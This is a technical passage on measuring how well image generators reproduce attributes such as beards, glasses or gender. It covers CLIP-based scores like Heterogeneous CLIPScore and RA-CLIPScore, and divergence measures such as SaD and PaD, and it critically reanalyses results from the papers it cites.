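The second formula gives the image $x$ the label of the closest anchor. Both sides of the comparison are now image embeddings, so the modality gap doesn't affect the result, and nobody has to describe the attribute in words. This helps with a style of clothing that has no common English name, or a trait that captions rarely mention.

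Wan and colleagues list three audits that labelled generated images by their distance in CLIP's space to images with known traits. One of them, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022), generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations with Stable Diffusion. It classed every flight attendant as female and 99 percent of the software developers as white. In the United States, 56 percent of software developers identified as white. That figure is self-reported, while the 99 percent comes from a model's classification of faces, so the gap of 43 points is not exact, but only very large labelling errors could account for all of it.

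Anchors have their own weakness. An average of photographs contains everything that the photographs have in common, including things the auditor didn't intend. Suppose 80 percent of the people in the "glasses" photographs are old, compared with 20 percent in the "no glasses" photographs. If $g$ stands for the change that glasses make to an embedding and $o$ for the change that old age makes, then

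$$
a_{\text{glasses}}-a_{\text{no glasses}}=(g+0.8\,o)-0.2\,o=g+0.6\,o
$$

An old person without glasses will therefore lie closer to the "glasses" anchor than a young person without glasses does. Text embeddings have a similar problem, but the auditor can do little about it there. With anchors, the auditor can balance age, lighting and background between the sets of photographs, or use pairs of pictures of the same people with and without glasses.

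Anchors usually come from real photographs. If generated images differ from real ones in CLIP's embedding space because of how they were made, their distance to an anchor includes some of that difference. When all the anchors are photographs, much of the difference should affect the distance to each one similarly and leave the label unchanged, but it can still change the label in borderline cases. Two image embeddings usually have a fairly high cosine similarity, so an image's distances to different anchors tend to be close together.

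### Heterogeneous CLIPScore

Kim and colleagues wanted a score for any attribute that can be named, on a scale that works for thousands of images, which neither softmax nor anchors provide. They were dissatisfied with CLIPScore because its values lie close together and it often gives opposite attributes similar scores for the same image. Their replacement, Heterogeneous CLIPScore (HCS), keeps only the last of the four terms in the split cosine, $x'\cdot t'$.

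The method needs two averages. $C_X$ is the average embedding of the training images, and $C_A$ is the average embedding of the attribute texts on the auditor's list. Subtracting them gives a vector for each image and one for each attribute $a$, and HCS is the cosine of the two, times 100:

$$
V_x=x-C_X,\qquad V_a=t_a-C_A,\qquad \text{HCS}(x,a)=100\cdot\cos(V_x,V_a)
$$

The scores can now be negative. An image gets a positive score for beards if it differs from the average image in the same direction as "beard" differs from the average attribute, and a negative score if it differs in the opposite direction. Generated images are scored with the same centre $C_X$ as the training images, because separate centres would tend to make the two sets' averages similar and hide the difference the auditor is looking for.

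Images and texts need separate centres. Kim and colleagues also tried a single centre, the average of all the images and texts together, and found it much less accurate. A single centre lies between the image and text regions, with every image on one side and every text on the other, so the modality gap dominates all the cosines.

Kim and colleagues compared HCS with CLIPScore on 28 CelebA attributes, after removing the subjective ones. For each attribute, they sorted the test images by score and counted the top $k$ as showing it, where $k$ was the number of images labeled in CelebA as showing it.

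| Score | Accuracy | F1 (micro) | F1 (macro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.798 | 0.575 | 0.450 |
| HCS | 0.817 | 0.616 | 0.519 |

F1 combines the share of images with the attribute that the method finds and the share of images it picks that have the attribute. Since the method picks as many images as there are to find, the two shares are equal, and F1 is the share of cases found. The micro version pools all the attributes, so common ones count for more, while the macro version weights each attribute equally. HCS therefore found 61.6 percent of the cases and CLIPScore 57.5 percent. The larger gain in the macro average suggests that HCS helps most with rarer attributes.

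The accuracy figures look better than they are. Each bearded man whom the method misses leaves a place in the top $k$ for someone without a beard, so there are two errors for every missed case. From this, one can work out how many of the labels were positive:

$$
\frac{1-0.817}{2\times(1-0.616)}\approx 0.24
$$

Always answering "no" would therefore have been right about 76 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for HCS. HCS improves on CLIPScore but still misses almost four in ten of the attributes that are present.

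The test also used the correct value of $k$, which a real auditor wouldn't know. The number of generated faces with beards is what the audit is meant to find. So the test shows how well HCS ranks images, but gives little evidence of whether it can estimate the proportion with beards.

HCS is also limited as a measure of strength because a cosine ignores length. The score depends on the direction in which an image differs from the average, not on how far it differs. Two portraits that differ from the average only in having more beard, one slightly and the other greatly, get the same score. Real portraits differ in many ways at once, so the score is closer to a measure of how much of a portrait's difference from the average is due to the beard. Adding a large red hat to a bearded man can therefore lower his beard score.

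### When one score is the negative of another

The dependence of HCS on the attribute list can go badly wrong, as Lu and colleagues showed in 2026. Suppose the list contains only two attributes, with text embeddings $t_p$ and $t_q$. The text centre lies halfway between them, at $C_A=(t_p+t_q)/2$. Subtracting it gives

$$
V_p=t_p-\frac{t_p+t_q}{2}=\frac{t_p-t_q}{2},\qquad V_q=t_q-\frac{t_p+t_q}{2}=-\frac{t_p-t_q}{2}
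$$

So $V_q=-V_p$. Reversing a vector reverses the sign of its cosine with any other vector, and therefore

$$
\text{HCS}(x,q)=-\text{HCS}(x,p)
$$

for every image. This follows from the subtraction alone, whatever the two attributes mean. Even synonyms such as "beard" and "facial hair" would become opposites.

For "young" and "old", an auditor would want the vector $t_{\text{young}}-t_{\text{old}}$. It drops what the two words have in common and keeps what separates them, giving a scale from old to young. A face closer to one end should be further from the other, so a second score adds no information but is harmless.

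The subtraction gives meaningless scores for attributes that don't exclude each other, such as a beard and glasses. Suppose a simplified CLIP space has one axis for beards and one for glasses, and the reference set has equal numbers of men with only a beard, only glasses, both and neither. The image centre is then in the middle of the four groups, and HCS gives the following scores.

| Man in the picture | HCS for "beard" | HCS for "glasses" |
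|---|---|---|
| Beard, no glasses | 100 | −100 |
| Glasses, no beard | −100 | 100 |
| Beard and glasses | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The man with a beard and glasses gets the same two scores as the man with neither. A generator that gave every man a beard and glasses would therefore get the same scores as one that produced only clean-shaven men without glasses. The clean-shaven man with glasses also gets a much lower beard score than the clean-shaven man without glasses.

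Longer lists soften the effect but don't remove it. The attribute vectors $V_a$ always add up to zero, because each is a difference from their common average. For any image, this means that

$$
\sum_a \lVert V_a\rVert\,\text{HCS}(x,a)=0
$$

No image can have a positive score for every attribute on the list, so if an image of a man with a beard, glasses, a hat and earrings scores high on some of these, it must score lower on other attributes. With twenty attributes, the reduction is spread over many others and may be small for each, but it is hard to predict which ones will be affected.

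Lu and colleagues showed this with a list of six attributes. On the same images, removing "long hair" from the list reduced the score for "short hair" to nearly zero, and removing "elder" almost doubled the score for "young". An auditor who uses HCS should therefore publish the full list and be suspicious of any finding that disappears when an unrelated attribute is removed. The auditor could also compute the text centre from a large, fixed collection of captions, so that scores depend on the collection instead of the list.

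### RA-CLIPScore

Lu and colleagues designed RA-CLIPScore to score each attribute separately. "RA" stands for "region and attribute", because the method also analyzes parts of the image. It uses CLIP without further training and works in four steps.

One way to score an attribute is to write two prompts, "This is a photo of {attribute}." and "This is a photo without {attribute}.", with text embeddings $t^+$ and $t^-$. A softmax over the image's similarities to these two embeddings gives a score between 0 and 1. The score for a beard then doesn't depend on the other attributes on the list, such as glasses.

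Second, the method computes this score for patches of the image as well as for the whole. A Vision Transformer passes its patches through a series of layers. In each layer, every patch takes in information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. After the last layer, CLIP keeps a single embedding that summarises the picture and throws the patch embeddings away. By then they have also lost much of their connection with a particular place. RA-CLIPScore keeps the summary, but takes the patches as they were before the last layer and skips the final exchange between them. For patch $j$, with embedding $x_j$, the score is

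$$
r_j=\frac{e^{x_j\cdot t^+}}{e^{x_j\cdot t^+}+e^{x_j\cdot t^-}}
$$

Lu and colleagues checked the patches against hand-drawn outlines of objects in COCO photographs. The average precision for finding the right patches was 0.179 out of 1 with the original patch embeddings and 0.626 with theirs.

A single patch may show only a bit of skin or a dark edge, so its score is noisy. The third step smooths the scores by mixing each patch's score with those of the patches to which it is related. The attention weights from the earlier layers already record these relations. If $A^l_{jk}$ is the weight that patch $j$ gives to patch $k$ in layer $l$, and the encoder has $L$ layers, the refined score is in essence

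$$
\tilde{r}_j=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\sum_k A^l_{jk}\,r_k
$$

The score of the summary embedding stays as it is. Finally, the method adds everything up, with more weight for the parts that lie closer to the positive prompt:

$$
\text{RA-CLIPScore}=\sum_j w_j\,\tilde{r}_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{x_j\cdot t^+}}{\sum_k e^{x_k\cdot t^+}}
$$

For glasses, the patches around the eyes should get more weight than a patch of wall. The sum includes the summary embedding, which matters for attributes such as gender that can't be determined from any single patch.

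The score depends on the difference between the embeddings of the two prompts. If CLIP ignored the word "without", the embeddings would be nearly the same and every image would score about one half. Lu and colleagues accept that CLIP handles negation badly, but argue that the difference only has to point in roughly the right direction. To check, they subtracted the embedding of "not young" from that of "young" and measured the cosine between the result and the embeddings of faces of different ages. The average was 0.037 for babies, 0.016 for children, 0.011 for adults and −0.027 for the elderly. The averages fall with age, as they should, but the adults' scores had a standard deviation of 0.030, six times the difference between the averages for children and adults. The test also covers only one attribute, so it doesn't show whether "without a double chin" works equally well.

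Lu and colleagues tested the finished score by repeating the CelebA experiment with the same 28 attributes plus twelve unrelated to faces, including "giraffe", "sofa" and "washing machine". The results, in percent, cover only the 28 face attributes.

| Score | Accuracy | F1 (micro) | F1 (macro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 79.44 | 54.52 | 44.04 |
| HCS | 79.30 | 54.20 | 42.12 |
| RA-CLIPScore | 79.75 | 55.20 | 45.03 |

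RA-CLIPScore came first on all three measures, but the gains were tiny. Its accuracy was 0.31 percentage points higher than plain CLIPScore's, or about three more correct labels in a thousand. It found 55.2 percent of the cases, compared with 54.5 percent for CLIPScore. By the same calculation as before, answering "no" every time would have given an accuracy of about 77 percent. These figures alone would hardly justify the method's added complexity. It did somewhat better on photographs of people performing ten kinds of action, which it labelled with 84.57 percent accuracy, compared with 82.68 percent for CLIPScore and 81.91 percent for HCS.

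In the test by Kim and colleagues, HCS had beaten CLIPScore by almost two points, but here it fell slightly behind. CLIPScore doesn't depend on the list, so the added attributes can't have affected it, and its accuracy was only about 0.4 points lower than in the earlier test. That small drop may come from the encoder, since the two teams used different versions of CLIP. HCS lost 2.4 points, so most of its loss probably comes from the giraffes and washing machines, which pulled the text centre away from faces.

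This is a fair warning about HCS, but few auditors of face generators would put "washing machine" on their list. On a sensible list, HCS may still match or outperform RA-CLIPScore, but the two tests differ too much to tell. Irrelevant attributes are a more realistic problem when a program writes the list, or when the generator produces all kinds of scenes and most attributes are irrelevant to most images.

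Accuracy depends on where each method draws the line between yes and no. An audit that compares whole distributions of scores doesn't need a line, so Lu and colleagues also measured how far apart the scores of images with and without an attribute lie. They used Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

$$
d=\frac{\lvert\mu_p-\mu_n\rvert}{\sqrt{(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_n^2)/2}}
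$$

Here $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for images that have the attribute, and $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are those for images that don't. A $d$ of 0 means the averages are equal, and a $d$ of 2 means they are two standard deviations apart. Because $d$ is a ratio, it can be used to compare scores on different scales. The test used 20 CelebA attributes, which Lu and colleagues divided into those that concern the whole image, those that occupy a small part of it, and others.

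| Attributes | CLIPScore | HCS | RA-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (11) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.13 |
| Local (5) | 1.47 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| Other (4) | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

If the scores of images with and without an attribute follow bell curves of equal width, an image with the attribute outscores one without it 72 percent of the time when $d$ is 0.83 and 79 percent of the time when $d$ is 1.13. For local attributes, the figure rises from 85 percent with CLIPScore to 92 percent with RA-CLIPScore. HCS is better than CLIPScore for local attributes but worse for the other two groups of attributes.

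RA-CLIPScore's $d$ varies widely across the global attributes, with a standard deviation of 0.91, almost as large as the average of 1.13. The attribute "male" reaches 3.16, so several others must lie well below the average, and for those the scores of images with and without the attribute overlap heavily. The image set was also unusual in mixing faces with pictures of furniture, which favors a score that can handle irrelevant images and puts HCS at a disadvantage. RA-CLIPScore's advantage could be smaller on a set of faces alone.

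Lu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed one at a time. Removing the paired prompts lowered the average $d$ for global attributes from 1.13 to 0.76, below plain CLIPScore. Removing the patches barely changed the average for global attributes (1.11) but lowered it for local attributes from 2.03 to 1.62. An auditor interested in gender or age could therefore get most of the benefit from the paired prompts alone, which are easy to add to any CLIP program. The patches are worth adding for glasses, earrings and other small things.

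The best reason to prefer RA-CLIPScore is probably that an attribute's score does not depend on the other attributes in the list. It also needs no average of the training images, so it can score a single image. However, the score depends on how the prompts are worded. Lu and colleagues tried four versions of the paired prompts and, for each version, ranked the attributes by how much they differed between two sets of images. The same attribute came first every time, but the full rankings agreed only moderately, with a coefficient of 0.45, where 1 is complete agreement.

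Lu and colleagues achieved the largest improvement in any of these tests by training on 1,000 labelled CelebA images. The training adjusted the context around each attribute's name, which was given to the text encoder as numbers instead of English words. Accuracy rose from 79.75 to 87.46 percent and macro F1 from 45.03 to 59.68. The gain applies to attributes labelled in the training images, so the method gives up some of the freedom to name any attribute. But an auditor with a short list of important attributes may gain more from labelling a thousand images than from choosing the best of the three formulas.

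## Comparing attribute distributions in real and generated images

Once every image is scored, the auditor has two sets of scores for each attribute, one from the reference images and one from the generated images. Comparing their averages is quick but can miss large differences. For example, if a generator turned every light beard into either a full beard or a clean-shaven chin, the average beard score might not change, but comparing the whole distributions would show the difference.

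Researchers compared attribute distributions in real and generated images before CLIP existed. The 2018 review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* describes a measure by Vedantam and colleagues that compares the values of an attribute in generated images with their distribution in the training set. Kim and colleagues used CLIP scores to do this for any attribute they could name. Their program turns the scores for each set of images into a smooth curve, then measures how far apart the two curves are.

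### Kernel density estimation

A histogram would show how the scores are distributed, but its shape depends on where the bins begin and end. Kernel density estimation avoids bins by placing a small bell curve on every score and averaging them. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the estimated density at any value $s$ is

$$
\hat p(s)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{s-s_i}{h}\right),\qquad K(u)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-u^2/2}
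$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the width of the bell curve centered on each score. With scores of 2, 3 and 9 and a bandwidth of 1, the curves at 2 and 3 overlap, so the density is 0.21 at 3, compared with 0.13 at 9 and 0.003 at 6.

A wide bandwidth may smooth away real features of the distribution, while a narrow one produces bumps that come from random variation in the sample. Kim and colleagues used Scott's rule, the default in a common statistics library, which sets the bandwidth for a single attribute to the scores' standard deviation times $n^{-1/5}$. The bandwidth is then 0.11 standard deviations for 50,000 images and 0.40 for 100 images. Most of their HCS distributions had one or two humps, and a wide bandwidth can merge two humps into one.

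Lu and colleagues used a simpler method in 2026, fitting a single bell curve to each list from its mean and standard deviation. This works badly for attributes that people either have or don't have. In their test of RA-CLIPScore, the average scores of people with and without glasses were about three standard deviations apart, so the scores for a set with many people in both groups form two humps. A single bell curve peaks between them, where there are few images. Two sets with the same mean and standard deviation will also get a divergence of zero, even if the scores form two humps in one set and one hump in the other.

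### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Both teams measure the distance between the curves with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For densities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$
\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,ds
$$

The formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at each score and averages it over the first distribution. The result is zero when the densities are identical, is never negative and has no upper limit. It also changes when $p$ and $q$ are swapped.

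For example, suppose an auditor sorts beard scores into low, middle and high, worth −10, 0 and 10 points. The table compares three invented generators with the real photographs.

| Images | Low | Middle | High | KL, real first | KL, generated first | Change in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | – | – |
| Generator 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.092 | 0.085 | −3.0 |
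| Generator 2 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0 |
| Generator 3 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.441 | 0.196 | −3.9 |

For Generator 1, the value with the real photographs first is

$$
0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=0.092
$$

Generator 2 has the same mean score as the photographs, but its divergence is larger than Generator 1's because it is missing most of the middle group. Generator 3 produces almost no full beards. Its divergence is nearly five times Generator 1's when the real photographs are the first argument, but only a little over twice as large when the generated images are first.

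Kim and colleagues put the real images first in the comparison, so their measure is most sensitive to attributes in those images that the generator leaves out. Lu and colleagues put the generated images first, which gives most weight to attributes that the generator adds. Both choices are defensible, but the first better suits an auditor worried about groups disappearing from the generated images.

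Values from the two papers are not comparable because of the swapped order and the different curves and attribute scores. The units also differ. The same generator, StyleGAN2, has an average divergence of 7.52 × 10⁻⁷ in the first paper and 2.25 × 10⁻³ in the second, about 3,000 times larger.

The first paper's values are too small to be ordinary KL divergences. If two bell curves have the same width and their means are $d$ standard deviations apart, the divergence is $d^2/2$. For two random samples of $n$ images each, chance differences between the means alone produce an average divergence of about $1/n$, or 3 × 10⁻⁵ for 30,000 images. Kim and colleagues report 0.61 × 10⁻⁷ for two such samples, about 500 times less. Their program evidently uses its own scale, which is fine as long as readers only compare values from the same program.

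Other measures are easier to interpret. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares the shares of races, ages and genders with equal shares, using both the KL divergence and the total variation distance. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. For Generator 1 it is 0.2, which means that 20 percent of the images would have to move to another group to match the photographs. The framework also converts KL to a scale from 0 to 1 by taking $e^{-\text{KL}}$. Its two "diversity scores" subtract $e^{-\text{KL}}$ and the total variation distance from 1, so they run in opposite directions, and perfectly equal shares score 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

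The choice of divergence may matter less for ranking generators. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* cites an experiment in which four other measures of distance ranked GANs consistently. That result doesn't show whether the measures would also agree on which attribute is worst in an audit.

### SaD, PaD and the mean difference

Single-attribute divergence (SaD) applies the KL divergence to each attribute in turn. For $M$ attributes, with $p_i$ the density of attribute $i$'s scores in the training images and $q_i$ the density in the generated images, the overall figure is the average:

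$$
\text{SaD}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,q_i)
$$

The individual terms are usually more useful to an auditor than their average, because they show which attributes differ most. To find out whether a generator produces too much or too little of an attribute, Kim and colleagues add the mean difference. For $N_x$ training images $x_i$, $N_y$ generated images $y_j$ and attribute $a$, the version that matches their explanation is

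$$
\text{mean difference}=\frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{j=1}^{N_y}\text{HCS}(y_j,a)-\frac{1}{N_x}\sum_{i=1}^{N_x}\text{HCS}(x_i,a)
$$

A positive value then means that the attribute is stronger in the generated images. The formula printed in *Attribute-Based Interpretable Metrics for Generative Models* (2024) has the two terms the other way round, which reverses the sign of every result. However, the paper's project page supports the version above, because it presents negative values for "plate" and "group" as evidence that Stable Diffusion omits these things. An auditor who used the printed formula would conclude that Stable Diffusion draws too many plates.

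Paired-attribute divergence (PaD) does the same for two attributes at a time. Each image is a point defined by its two attribute scores. The program estimates one density for the real images and one for the generated images, then computes the KL divergence between them. PaD is the average over all pairs of attributes (190 pairs for 20 attributes).

Suppose half the people in a real set are men. Men with glasses make up 18 percent of the set and women with glasses 2 percent. In the generated set, the two figures are reversed. Both sets have equal numbers of men and women and 20 percent with glasses, so the divergence is zero for each attribute alone. For the pair it is

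$$
0.18\ln\frac{0.18}{0.02}+0.32\ln\frac{0.32}{0.48}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.18}+0.48\ln\frac{0.48}{0.32}=0.42
$$

A high PaD doesn't always mean that a generator combines attributes wrongly, however. The divergence of a pair splits into two parts:

$$
\text{KL}\big(p(a,b)\,\|\,q(a,b)\big)=\text{KL}\big(p(a)\,\|\,q(a)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\Big[\text{KL}\big(p(b\,|\,a)\,\|\,q(b\,|\,a)\big)\Big]
$$

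The first part is the divergence of attribute $a$ alone. The second is the average difference in $b$ among images with the same score for $a$. If a generator produces too much makeup, every pair that includes makeup will have a higher divergence, even if the makeup appears on the right people. If all attributes were independent in both sets, the average PaD would be exactly twice the average SaD. In Lu and colleagues' results for four face generators, it is 2.2 to 2.3 times as large. Most of their average PaD could therefore come from single attributes, so an auditor looking for odd combinations should compare each pair's divergence with those of its two attributes.

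Kim and colleagues also tried groups of three attributes. The true divergence can't fall when an attribute is added, but their average fell from 19.8 for pairs to 13.9 for triplets at 50,000 images. Their values for different numbers of attributes are evidently on different scales, so the factor of two can't be used to interpret their results.

### Tests with known changes

To test SaD and PaD on a known difference, Kim and colleagues started with two separate sets of 30,000 FFHQ photographs and gradually added edited photographs to one of them. They made the edits with DiffuseIT, a program that changes an image to fit a prompt, using the prompts "makeup" and "bangs". SaD and PaD rose steadily as the number of edited images grew, while the usual quality measures hardly changed. The largest contributions to the two scores came from makeup or bangs, and from attribute pairs that are rare in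 the photographs, such as a man with makeup.

The rise could have come from traces left by the editing program. To rule this out, Kim and colleagues added photographs edited with the neutral prompt "person" and, in a separate run, added unedited ones. Neither addition raised SaD or PaD. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with RA-CLIPScore and got the same pattern. They also added pictures of chairs to 50,000 COCO photographs, and again both measures rose, though less smoothly.

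In another test, Kim and colleagues took two sets of 50,000 CelebA photographs and removed an attribute from the second by replacing people who wore glasses with people who didn't.

| People with glasses, first set | People with glasses, second set | SaD | PaD | Attribute contributing most to SaD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,325 | 3,260 | 0.63 | 3.42 | Beard |
| 3,325 | 2,000 | 0.89 | 4.05 | Glasses |
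| 3,325 | 1,000 | 1.54 | 5.66 | Glasses |
| 3,325 | 0 | 3.25 | 11.59 | Glasses |

Kim and colleagues describe the rise in SaD as linear, but it accelerates. Going from 2,000 people with glasses to 1,000 adds 0.65 to SaD, and removing the last 1,000 adds 1.71. This is expected when the real images come first in the formula, because the ratio grows without limit as a group disappears. SaD is therefore better at detecting that a trait has vanished than that it has become rarer. When almost 40 percent of the people with glasses had been removed, SaD had risen by only 0.26.

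The first row compares two sets of ordinary photographs with nearly the same number of glasses, yet SaD isn't zero and the beard still ranks as the "worst" attribute. Any ranking of attributes will put something at the top, so an auditor should split the reference set in two at random, measure the divergence between the halves, and ignore attributes whose divergence doesn't clearly exceed that baseline.

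### The eyeglasses test

In one test, Kim and colleagues changed how attributes were combined while keeping the frequency of each attribute fixed. They drew three sets of 10,000 CelebA photographs with the same numbers of men, women and people with glasses. In sets A and B only men wore glasses, and in set C only women did.

| Comparison | SaD | PaD | PaD for men and glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.52 | 6.14 | 5.68 |
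| A and C | 1.51 | 9.60 | 251.34 |

SaD was unaffected by the swap, as it should be, and the divergence for the pair "men" and "glasses" rose 44-fold. But the average PaD rose by only 56 percent because it is taken over 190 pairs, so a complete reversal of who wears glasses would be easy to miss.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test and reported SaD for glasses separately. With RA-CLIPScore, it rose from 4.52 between sets A and B to 693.97 between sets A and C. They present this as a sign that the measure is sensitive, but if the same number of people wore glasses in each set, SaD for glasses should hardly have changed.

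One possible explanation is that the glasses score also depends on gender. Suppose wearing glasses adds 10 points and being a man adds 4. In each set, half the people are men and 20 percent of all people wear glasses. In set A, the men with glasses score 14, the other men 4 and the women 0. In set C, the women with glasses score 10, the other women 0 and the men 4. The mean is 4 in both sets, but the standard deviation is 5.3 in set A and 3.5 in set C, so SaD changes even though the share of people with glasses is the same. A real audit with such a score could report a problem with glasses when the only change is in who wears them.

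The other explanation is that sets A and C contained different numbers of people with glasses. Lu and colleagues don't give these numbers in the paper or its supplement. If they drew the sets at random under the rule that only one gender wears glasses, the share of people with glasses would differ between the sets unless men and women in CelebA wore glasses equally often.

Their results for HCS favour this second explanation. In the same repeat, SaD for glasses with HCS rose from 3.89 to 93.86, while the figure for the other attributes rose from 3.43 to 5.94. Averaged over all 20 attributes, that would be a threefold rise. Kim and colleagues also used HCS, on sets with equal numbers, and found no rise. A difference between the sets is the simplest way to reconcile these results, but it isn't proven, because the two teams also used different versions of CLIP, slightly different attribute lists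 and different curves. Counting the images with glasses in each set would settle the question, and CelebA's labels make this easy.

PaD also rose in the repeat, from 2.80 to 79.00 with RA-CLIPScore. If the shares did differ, the increase doesn't show how well PaD detects a broken combination, because a change in the number of glasses would also raise PaD.

### How many images the measures need

Random differences between two sets always add to a divergence, because it can't be negative. A small sample therefore makes a generator look worse on average, and also makes the result less certain. Kim and colleagues measured both effects with StyleGAN3 and five random seeds. The table gives the mean for each number of images, with the standard deviation in brackets.

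| Images | SaD | PaD |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.56 (0.35) | 24.02 (0.58) |
| 30,000 | 7.89 (0.19) | 20.32 (0.30) |
| 50,000 | 7.85 (0.16) | 19.76 (0.25) |
| 70,000 | 7.83 (0.12) | 19.43 (0.21) |

SaD is nearly stable from 30,000 images, but PaD is still falling slightly at 70,000. The recommended sample of about 50,000 images is a sensible compromise. Using the same number for every generator is more important. If one generator were evaluated on 10,000 images and an equally good one on 50,000, the first would score 22 percent worse on PaD.

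The standard deviations also help show which differences are too small to trust. At 50,000 images, StyleGAN2 had an SaD of 7.52 and StyleGAN3 had 7.79. With a standard deviation of 0.16 for each, two equally good generators would typically differ by about 0.2, so a gap of 0.27 doesn't establish which one is better.

Face generators can produce 50,000 images with little compute, but an audit of a text-to-image generator often has only a hundred images per prompt. With a hundred images, chance differences between the means produce an ordinary KL divergence of about 0.01, 500 times as much as with 50,000. Counting the images that show each group is more practical than estimating curves when an audit reports results for each occupation separately.

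### What the measures found about generators

The generators that Kim and colleagues compared are now old, so the findings matter mainly as examples of what such an audit can detect. In the best-known finding, ProjectedGAN did well on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) but had the highest SaD of the face generators, 17.61. Some of its pictures showed babies with beards. ProjectedGAN is trained to match the embedding statistics of the photographs, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it doesn't learn from this which attributes occur together.

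The bearded babies are real failures, but the averages offer little support for the broader conclusion. ProjectedGAN's PaD was 2.4 times its SaD, compared with 2.6 times for StyleGAN2, which did best on both measures. So ProjectedGAN doesn't seem to do worse on pairs than expected from its errors on single attributes. Its three worst pairs were man and woman, red lips and makeup, and child and makeup, and each included at least one of its three worst single attributes, which were makeup, woman and child.

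The ranking also depends on the encoder. When SigLIP replaced CLIP, ProjectedGAN rose from last to fifth among seven generators, and a latent diffusion model came last. StyleSwin, a transformer-based GAN, rose from third to first. An auditor should therefore check the ranking with at least one other encoder before naming the worst generator.

Kim and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 on COCO captions, using 30 attributes drawn from those captions. Version 1.5 did about twice as well.

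| Version | SaD | PaD | Worst attributes, with mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24.37 | 60.71 | Plate (−1.9), group (−1.6), building (−1.6) |
| 2.1 | 48.23 | 106.86 | Group (−3.7), plate (−2.5), person (−2.7) |

All six mean differences are negative, so both versions tended to leave out things that the captions mention. Version 2.1 had particular trouble with groups of people, although it reportedly had the better FID. The measures therefore revealed a specific weakness that a single quality score didn't show, as their designers had hoped. Because the comparison is with COCO photographs, it doesn't show whether either version departs from its own training data.

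Kim and colleagues also concluded from cat images that diffusion models struggle with colours, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their diffusion model, iDDPM, had an SaD of 46.93 for colour attributes and 32.48 for shape attributes, but these scores came from different attribute lists, and HCS depends on the list. iDDPM also reproduced colours much better than the GAN StyleGAN2, whose colour SaD was 112.06. The more specific observation that striped and dotted fur were among iDDPM's worst attributes is more useful.

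The comparison using the latent diffusion model (LDM) has the most independent support. LDM removes noise from a compressed version of the image. Users choose the number of steps, and more steps should give better pictures. Both teams tested it on faces with 50 and 200 steps.

| Generator | SaD, Kim and colleagues | SaD, Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 | 2.25 |
| StyleGAN3 | 7.79 | 2.98 |
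| LDM, 50 steps | 10.42 | 5.64 |
| LDM, 200 steps | 14.04 | 6.44 |

The values are on different scales, but both columns rank the four in the same order and show SaD getting worse with more steps. This ranking is fairly credible because it holds across two attribute scores and two ways of fitting the curves. The papers disagree about FID. Kim and colleagues report that it improved with 200 steps, and they treat the contrast with SaD as one of their main findings. Lu and colleagues found that FID got worse too, from 8.85 to 9.53. Their results therefore support the claim that more steps make the attributes worse, but not the claim that FID misses the problem.

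The worst result in Lu and colleagues' column is an average divergence of 0.00644. If the differences came only from shifts in the means, this would correspond to a typical shift of roughly 0.11 standard deviations per attribute. These differences are quite small, and nobody would notice them by looking at a few dozen faces.

A few attributes can also account for almost all of an average. Lu and colleagues scored three other generators on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet and found an average SaD of 0.77 for StyleGAN-XL, 363 for a latent diffusion model and 430 for BigGAN. For the latent diffusion model and BigGAN, the standard deviations across classes were about three times the averages. Some classes must therefore have values far above the average, so a median, or a list of the worst classes, would describe a typical class better.

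### Where attributes appear in the picture

SaD shows that an attribute's scores differ but not where in the picture the difference lies. Lu and colleagues added regional single-attribute divergence (R-SaD), which uses the patch scores from RA-CLIPScore. For patch $j$ and attribute $a$, it subtracts the average score in $M$ generated images from the average in $N$ real ones:

$$
\text{R-SaD}_j(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\tilde r_j^{\,\text{real},n}(a)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\tilde r_j^{\,\text{gen},m}(a)
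$$

R-SaD is a difference of averages, although its name suggests a KL divergence. A positive value at a location means that the attribute is stronger there in the real images. This sign convention is the opposite of the one Kim and colleagues describe for the mean difference. The resulting map shows, for example, whether a generator puts telephones too far to the left.

On ImageNet, BigGAN tended to draw electric guitars at an angle of about 45 degrees, while the guitars in the photographs had more varied positions. The latent diffusion model placed burritos too high in the picture. StyleGAN-XL put rotary telephones in more varied places than in the photographs, where most are in the centre. R-SaD counts this as a departure too, although a user might well prefer the variety.

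Lu and colleagues adjust each map's colours to run from 0 to 1, so a small difference can look as big as a large one, and readers also need the numbers. On patch scores that run from 0 to 1, the absolute difference averaged over patches and classes was 0.0136 for StyleGAN-XL, 0.0146 for the latent diffusion model and 0.0232 for BigGAN.

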